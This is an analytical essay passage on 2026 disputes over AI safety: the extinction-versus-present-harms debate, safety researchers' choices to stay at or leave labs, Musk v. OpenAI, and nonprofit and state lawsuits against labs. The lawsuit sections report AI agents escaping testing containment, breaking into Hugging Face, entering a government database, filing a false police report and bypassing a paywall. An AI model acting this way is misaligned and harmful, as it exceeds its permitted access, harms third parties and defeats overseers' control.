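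Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the charge of distraction after Coxon's resignation. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she complained that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while neglecting present dangers, and noted that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare or the environmental impact of data centres.

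The general reply is that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", sums up this argument in its title. The argument is sound, but it justifies only some attention to extinction, and Khlaaf and Shoker object to the share of attention extinction gets.

### Testing whether extinction talk crowds out other worries

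Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate problems and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

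The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capacity for immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One exception was in the second study, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a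 rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence against Khlaaf and Shoker, who are more concerned with what governments and companies do. A legislator who worries about both surveillance and extinction may only have time to write one bill. A better test of their claim would follow research budgets, hearings and laws over several years.

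The press may also behave differently from its readers. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, observes that the hacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 got far less coverage than Coxon's resignation and his predictions of extinction. The essay gives no count of articles, but it plausibly explains the difference by saying that hacks are in the news every day and that these did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon's story did not quite crowd out the hacks, though, because they had already failed to hold the public's attention before he resigned.

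Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes a related complaint from Bender, one of the four who answered the pause letter, about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on its dangers, and either ignore outside critics or label them as sceptics. Her charge is about which people get heard, so an experiment on readers' worries cannot settle it.

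Anyone trying to win public support has a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about threats to jobs and children mobilised people most. The response to Coxon's posts ten months later suggests that a frightened insider can hold the public's attention in a way that a campaign message does not.

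### Working at a lab one believes is dangerous

A different dispute divides people who agree that AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the title is right, Anthropic's founding argument fails, because it doesn't matter whether a careful or careless company builds superintelligence first. A talented safety researcher who helps Anthropic keep up with OpenAI would only make the disaster come sooner.

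Other critics point to safety researchers' past work. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in January 2020 some of them published a paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and computing power. The critics say this showed every competitor how to build better models. They make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed the method to align AI with human wishes, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The critics also say that the presence of so many safety researchers reassured donors, recruits and officials that someone responsible was in charge.

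OpenAI's defenders usually reply that another company would soon have done the same. Critics can point to Google as some evidence against this. Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its leaders did not commit to large language models on OpenAI's scale until ChatGPT alarmed them. OpenAI's work may well have brought the race forward by years, though this can't be tested.

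But this applies much less to a person joining Anthropic now, when several rich labs are already racing and one more employee will hardly change the speed. The good that one more employee can do is also small. A recruit has to compare two small effects, and neither the critics nor the defenders have measured them.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is an unusually full reply. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and was leaving to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future. He also wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any company build it with today's knowledge.

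He took the job anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading lab can show others how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. He adds that one person's work can be worthwhile even at an organisation that does harm overall, so deciding whether Anthropic does more good than harm would not settle what he should do.

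Carlsmith disagrees with people who would put all their effort into stopping development. He argues that many proposed pauses are meant to buy time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make advanced systems safe. An indefinite ban would reduce the need for this research, but he does not want to rely on getting one.

He accepts that his move may signal more approval of Anthropic than he feels, and he wrote the essay partly to correct this. He recognises that his salary and shares could distort his judgment, and that too many safety researchers may already work at one company. He also raises the objection that his work on better instructions for Claude will do little if most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions.

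All this makes it hard to call him insincere, but his bet also depends on whether people inside a lab can change how it behaves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, which is some evidence that one lab can influence others. But Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay dangerous work only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Employing some of the most worried people in the industry did not prevent this change. The Pentagon dispute is mixed evidence, because OpenAI took the work on terms that Anthropic had refused but then tightened the contract's surveillance clause.

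Lab employees have more obviously influenced the public debate. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed the July 2026 letter asking Washington for tools to slow AI. A letter from as many people with no lab experience would probably have got less attention. But the signatories turned to the government, which suggests that they did not expect their employers to slow down alone.

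Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, went further in a September 2026 essay called "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira (2026) lists in the references of *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Critics have good reason to dislike that title, because if a lab has to be in the lead to make AI safer, then any work that makes Claude more capable counts as safety work.

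Nobody seems to have measured how much safety researchers add to a lab's respectability. In September 2026, Anthropic's own staff made the company look more alarming by publicly agreeing with Coxon about the danger. The charge that safety researchers make labs look respectable is therefore fairer against those who keep their fears private than against those who speak openly.

### When the disagreement is about the odds

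Well-informed people differ widely about how dangerous AI is. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, a larger group that included 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of this century, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The first forecast's extra hundred years explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless", but thinks the lower figures are more likely to be right.

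Suppose one research programme would remove a millionth of whatever extinction risk exists, and another, at the same cost, would save 500 people from present harms. If extinction would kill 8 billion people and has probability p, the first programme saves 8,000 × p lives on average. That is 2,400 lives at p = 30% and 32 at p = 0.4%. People who hold these two estimates should fund different programmes, and each will think the other is neglecting safety. Longtermists would also count everyone who might live later, which could favour the extinction programme even at 0.4%, so their disagreement with Gebru is about values as well as probabilities.

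Different expectations about when superintelligence will arrive can divide people in the same way. Someone who expects it within three years may see little use in a ten-year effort to write engineering standards, while someone who expects it around 2050 may consider that effort the most important work to do.

To show that people have a weak commitment to safety, an accuser has to compare what they do with what they believe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*. He may be badly wrong, but building AI doesn't make him a hypocrite. Amodei puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, so he owes people an explanation for building it. His explanation is that others would do it less carefully, and a critic has to challenge that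 explanation, not just cite his estimate.

People who share much the same fear can act in opposite ways. Joe Benton managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In September 2026 he announced that he had left, writing that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". According to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*, he wanted to inform the public from outside and called on people to demand that labs disclose their safety incidents, near misses and progress towards recursive self-improvement. His evidence included the attack on Hugging Face, which is both a present harm and a possible sign of worse to come.

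Benton's former manager, Evan Hubinger, has stayed at Anthropic. He moved there from MIRI because he wanted to be closer to the most capable models. Benton wrote that when Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, "he means it".

The two men seem to disagree mainly about what one person can change. Hubinger is in the right place if the hardest problem is technical and requires access to unreleased models, and Benton is if the hardest problem is that competition makes every lab spend too little on safety while the public can't see what is going on. Calling Hubinger complicit or Benton a quitter does not show that either lacks commitment.

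People who stay can make their commitment easier to check by saying in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith, for example, wrote that he would have a strong reason to quit if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wanted.

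## Charges from governments and in court

A journalist who wants to know what a lab's managers said about a safety test has to find someone willing to tell. A court can order the lab to hand over the messages. It can also make witnesses testify under oath, when lying is a crime, and face cross-examination. If the accuser wins, the judge can order the lab to pay or to change what it does.

These powers improve the evidence only once a case is under way. The complaint that starts a lawsuit is an allegation, which lawyers write to persuade, usually before they have seen much of the other side's paperwork. Official investigators can demand answers, but the opening of an inquiry shows only that somebody had a suspicion. A finding by a judge, jury or regulator is far stronger evidence, though it addresses only the legal question in the case, which may not be whether the lab is safe.

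### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft is the main case in which one lab's owner took a safety complaint about another lab to trial. Legum (2026) reported in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit, and that his lawyer told the jury the defendants "stole a charity".

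The legal claims included breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk wanted $150 billion (Legum puts the damages at $134 billion), Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which had turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI answered that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI costs far more than donations could cover, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

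Musk could have won his case against OpenAI without proving that any of its models was dangerous. Safety was indirectly relevant because, if OpenAI's charitable mission was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, carelessness would be some evidence that it had abandoned that mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to stop the lawyers from going much further. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to Associated Press' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

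The most damaging safety evidence came from a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Murati was describing a specific statement about one model, and OpenAI's lawyers would know whether they had cleared it. She also risked prosecution if she lied. But she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she briefly replaced Altman when the board fired him in November 2023. The board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it fits her account, although the board may have formed that view partly from what she and other executives told it. Her testimony is good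 evidence about Altman's honesty but weaker evidence about OpenAI's testing, because a false statement about the lawyers doesn't show what tests the model went through.

Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, described three other witnesses who each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Rosie Campbell had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, another witness had voted to fire Altman while on the board, and the third was an expert on nonprofit governance. Campbell was best placed to judge the safety work, though like Leike she had seen it from one part of the company.

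Musk's only expert witness on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who charged $5,000 an hour. Russell told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users who spiral into psychosis. He also warned that whichever company reached AGI first would have a very big advantage, a warning that applies to Musk's own company, xAI, as much as to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers persuaded the judge to limit what he could say about human extinction. They established on cross-examination that he had not assessed OpenAI's corporate structure or its particular safety policies, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that he had given the jurors a serious way to think about the race to AGI but had not answered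 the central legal question.

### How xAI was used against Musk

OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly brought up Musk's own AI company, xAI. William Savitt, their lead attorney, suggested that Musk had not minded commercial AI when he expected to control it, and that his fears grew when others took the leading roles, according to TVN24's *Elon Musk w sporze z OpenAI. Miliarder jako strażnik sztucznej inteligencji*. Savitt also confronted Musk with having called members of OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Musk's puzzlement about "safety cards" looked worse because xAI publishes them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. The judge also remarked, while the jury was out of the room, that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

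These are reasons to discount what Musk says about OpenAI, but they don't weaken Murati's sworn testimony. Showing that the donor was a hypocrite also could not have made any misuse of charitable money lawful. It would have been more useful to ask whether xAI treats its own safety critics any better. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns.

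### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge did not have to follow their advisory verdict, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed his claims.

Plaintiffs have three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for Musk's first count, August 2022 for his second and November 2021 for his third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk argued that he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. OpenAI, which had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known years earlier.

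The jury found that Musk's claim was late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, let alone whether it was careless about safety. Both sides afterwards claimed more than the verdict established. Musk wrote that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!", though the jury had not found that they stole anything. Savitt said that the verdict confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not ruled on why Musk sued.

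Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. This is separate from the appeal that International Business Times reported under way that summer, which xAI brought in a case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A judge had dismissed that case for the second time in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Winning an appeal on the dates in the main case would probably give Musk another chance to argue that OpenAI betrayed its mission, but it would not show that OpenAI did so.

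### Four nonprofits against five labs

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court that is almost entirely about the danger of AI, a subject Musk's case barely touched. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, Musk's AI business. The groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

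The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in general, not only those that affect competition. A plaintiff can use it to challenge a business practice that another law or public policy condemns. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups challenge five practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. They argue that these practices violate California's policies for developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from intruders. A public nuisance is a harm to something the whole community shares, such as a factory's pollution of a river.

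The labs might argue that their agents acted on their own, but the plaintiffs cite a California law that bars AI developers from using that defence. The plaintiffs must also show that they have standing to sue, and they claim that the labs' models have forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Some of the harm alleged in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) has already happened. The complaint begins with the attack on Hugging Face, then lists incidents in which agents got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Anthropic's models were responsible for the last two, so the list supports a complaint about more than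 one lab.

### Using the executives' warnings against them

The plaintiffs base most of their argument about future harm on the defendants' own warnings, which they say are "not wrong". They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also quote Musk on "civilization destruction", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They cite a warning in Anthropic's prospectus, as amended that same week, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

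These statements are strong evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but weaker evidence of how large it is. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed. Amodei gave the other 75% to AI going well, and his estimate was for AI as a whole, which depends on governments and other companies as well as Anthropic. A judge would also need evidence about what would happen if these five labs stopped while DeepSeek and Mistral, which the groups did not sue, continued.

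The groups' quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is much milder than the others. It refers to "many important concerns" and to keeping humanity in control. If executives' warnings decided the case, the labs that had been frankest about the danger would be the easiest to stop, and lawyers would tell their clients to stop giving estimates of the risk. A company selling shares can't keep quiet, though, because it has to tell investors about serious risks. The groups could reply that a company which sincerely believes it might kill everyone should not escape a lawsuit because it was honest about it.

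Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the complaint, said in a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* that it is "patently illegal" for a company to release products it knows are unsafe in any respect. That standard is too broad, since every carmaker knows its cars are unsafe in some respect. The plaintiffs need the narrower claim that these companies are creating a danger so large, with so little control over it, that no benefit could justify it.

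Even if the judge accepted that, the order would be hard to write. The judge would have to define what makes one model more capable than another, even though a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. The order would also leave every existing model in use, including those behind the incidents in the complaint.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No defendant had filed an answer in court by the day after the groups sued. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* noted that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that autumn that they would support slowing the whole industry. Those statements make it harder for their companies to argue that a slower pace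 would itself be harmful, but the companies can still argue that a court order against five of them is the wrong way to slow the industry.

### What state officials want

Officials have more power than nonprofits, but they also have interests of their own. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular company over harm to children is a good way to get public attention. They compete with other states for attention and settlements, and with the federal government over who should regulate AI. The Trump administration has mostly left that regulation to the companies. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggested that an August 2026 settlement with Meta over teenagers and social media might have made attorneys general more eager to pursue such cases. A government can also be the accused company's customer, as in Anthropic's dispute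 with the Pentagon.

Officials can also have reasons not to accuse AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California risks some of its own revenue by suing OpenAI, which makes its charge a little more credible than one from a state with nothing to lose.

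By late November, 11 states had sued OpenAI.

| State | Sued in 2026 | Main allegation | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | Among other things, no new models without outside oversight |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
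| California | 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it | Changes in its practices, civil penalties and the profits from the risky conduct |
| Oregon | 17 November | OpenAI knowingly endangered children and misled parents | At least $2.035 billion, plus civil penalties |

Eight of these 11 suits, the October complaints, share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than eight. It is more informative that Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one both accuse OpenAI, since the two rarely want to help each other, but their accusations are mostly different.

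Florida asked for outside oversight in a September motion, which was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

Oregon's case is about a finished product, so anyone with an account can test part of the state's case. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), a post hostile to the suit, the state relies partly on tests of ChatGPT for Teens by Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families. In more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot failed a quarter of the time to offer any resource, such as a hotline. The state also quotes ChatGPT's conversations with people who later died by suicide, but a court still has to decide how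 far the chatbot contributed to each death. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

### California's demand for answers

California's complaint is the clearest example of what legal power adds to an accusation, and of how a company can resist that power. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI then admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

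Rivals and journalists rarely get a number like this, because a lab has little reason to volunteer it. It is also hard to interpret. The count is OpenAI's own, but as described by its opponent, and a loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a swarm of agents attacking another company. Eighty incidents in a few thousand tests would also be alarming in a different way from 80 in many millions. Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to give the details that would resolve these questions, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

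OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published technical and independent reports on the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI was being singled out for a problem that every major lab had found. The incidents involving Anthropic's models lend some support to that last claim. But it only answers the charge that OpenAI is worse than its rivals, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering the public regardless of what its rivals do.

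Bonta's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had called it a "warning shot", which suggests that nobody had expected it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, even though it had told the public that it tested them under strict control.

Labs have to test what a model can do without safeguards, so removing them for a test isn't careless in itself, but safety then depends on containment and monitoring. Bonta alleges more specifically that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Logs and staff messages could show who saw those signs and when. The state would have strong evidence of a poor safety culture if managers saw the signs and carried on, but if nobody noticed them, it would have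 evidence of weak monitoring, which is a serious failing but a different one.

Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Leike and Robinson said something similar after they left OpenAI, based on what they had seen. For now Bonta is inferring this from what went wrong, but unlike them he may be able to get the internal records.

### Promises with weaker enforcement

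The title of Bonta's complaint names two laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law. It does not name SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, which the Midas Project has alleged OpenAI broke when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That allegation depends on the disputed wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Bonta's case, which is about agents breaking into Hugging Face, can be decided without settling that dispute. The older laws also let Bonta ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the penalties under SB 53 are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

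In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties formally accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety commitment over its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's report was late, but the Seoul commitments set no deadline for it, the same difficulty faced by the researchers who complained about Grok 4. The parliamentarians had no subpoena or sworn testimony to support their accusation, and Google faced no penalty if they were right. As legislators, though, they could vote for a law that sets a deadline.

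## The opposite charge: that safety warnings are exaggerated or self-serving

Officials in Washington were accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI while state attorneys general were suing OpenAI for taking them too lightly. The charge of exaggeration is that a lab overstates the risks for profit or influence. People who make it usually mean both that the warnings are wrong and that the labs don't believe them. These two claims need different evidence, because a lab could easily be wrong but honest.

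### From a warning to a motive

The most common version of the charge is about regulatory capture, and it has four steps:

1. A lab warns that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. The warning persuades governments to adopt costly rules.
3. Those rules hurt smaller companies, and companies that give their models away, more than they hurt the lab.
4. So the lab gave the warning in order to get the rules.

It is unclear whether the labs' warnings lead to rules, and if Anthropic's warnings are a plan to win federal rules, the plan has not worked very well. California passed SB 53 with Anthropic's support, but Washington has been harder to persuade. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model changed the White House's mind, but also mentions other causes, including growing public worry about AI in both parties. Anthropic had announced that the model could outdo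 "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before their release. Trump then put off signing the order, and the White House made the review voluntary. By September Trump was calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News.

The third step depends on how the rule works. Many compliance costs are the same for a large company as for a small one. If an audit costs $5 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, made this argument in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that he said Claude had mostly written. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated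 American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

But a size threshold can remove the problem. SB 53 applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. With a threshold like that, the start-up would pay nothing, and the audit would take the largest share of revenue, 1%, from a company just over the threshold.

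Erickson thinks the most exposed competitor is Meta, which made over $60 billion in profit in 2025 and could easily pay for audits. Meta's difficulty would be its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model or stop people from removing its refusals, so a rule requiring lasting control over a model would hurt open developers of every size. The rule might still be justified, because being unable to recall a dangerous model is a real drawback.

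Even if the first three steps were true, they would mean only that a lab had something to gain, and the fourth wouldn't follow. A lab that was honestly afraid of AI would give the same warnings, ask for many of the same rules and gain just as much. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the evidence is about as likely if the lab is sincere as if it is scheming, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

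Better evidence for the charge would show a lab doing something a sincere lab probably wouldn't. The clearest would be internal messages in which executives called the risk small, or chose what to warn about based on how it would affect competitors. Nobody making the charge has produced such messages. Other evidence would be a lab warning about a rival's model while staying quiet about its own equally dangerous one, or losing interest in the danger once a favourable law had passed.

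Erickson comes closer when he notes that Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asks Congress for audits and transparency but does not mention product liability, a company's duty to pay for harm its products do. Liability grows with the harm, so it could cost Anthropic far more than an audit. An omission from one essay is weak evidence, though, and the text of a bill, such as the Anthropic draft that later leaked, is a better guide to what a lab wants. A lab could also honestly want more than liability, because liability compensates people after the harm is done. Mark Zuckerberg argued in the same month as Amodei's essay that competition and liability give every lab enough reason to be careful. Weeks earlier, as Thomas reported for Reuters, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its apps to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing,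 but if the claims were true, liability had not prevented the harm.

### The accusers and their interests

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, describes him asking what the company's agenda was.

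Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". In October, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. He attributed the proposal to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He said the body would really be a government agency that had to approve every model, a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that China would win while models waited for approval, and that the outcome would be "pure regulatory capture".

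A slow queue would be a good reason to reject the proposal, but it would delay Anthropic's models too. To demonstrate regulatory capture, Sacks would need to show that the agency would let Anthropic through faster than its rivals or keep rivals out.

Sacks has interests of his own. Venture capitalists like him invest in start-ups, which he says these rules would damage. 404 Media, which criticized Clark's essay almost as harshly as Sacks did, argued that working for the president gave Sacks and Musk a much better way to shape AI rules to benefit their companies and investments.

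Yann LeCun's objection is more scientific. He has called claims of existential risk complete nonsense and warned that they may serve as a pretext for rules that strengthen already powerful companies, according to Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026). He thinks today's systems lack the internal models of the world that real reasoning requires, and that AGI may not arrive in his lifetime. Meta, his former employer, benefits when open models circulate freely. If he is right about the technology, the warnings are mistaken, but Amodei can still believe them. The warnings could also serve as a pretext without any lab being dishonest, since a lobbyist or politician can exploit a warning that someone else gave in good faith.

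In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Uljan Sharka accused the labs of lying and stood by the word when asked if he was comfortable seeing it in print. Sharka runs Domyn, which the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model. He claimed that AI progress had levelled off and that labs trained their supposedly autonomous agents to behave in frightening ways. In his view, talk of doom props up the companies' valuations before they sell shares, and any delay it causes gives them time to build something that lives up to the hype. VandeHei noted that Sharka was pitching a rival product, AI systems that a customer owns and controls.

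Sharka's evidence was his years of building AI systems, which he called "digital books" that do what you tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI answered that their fears come from private tests of models he has never seen. Outsiders can't check that reply, which weakens it. But Sharka's description doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into a real company, and METR could then ask that company about it. OpenAI has since faced a subpoena and a lawsuit over the attack, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI staged it.

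### Mensch's double charge

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, accuses his American rivals of both exaggeration and carelessness. On 29 September 2026 he told CNBC that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mensch also said companies need systems to contain AI agents, and that Mistral supplies its customers with tools to monitor their agents.

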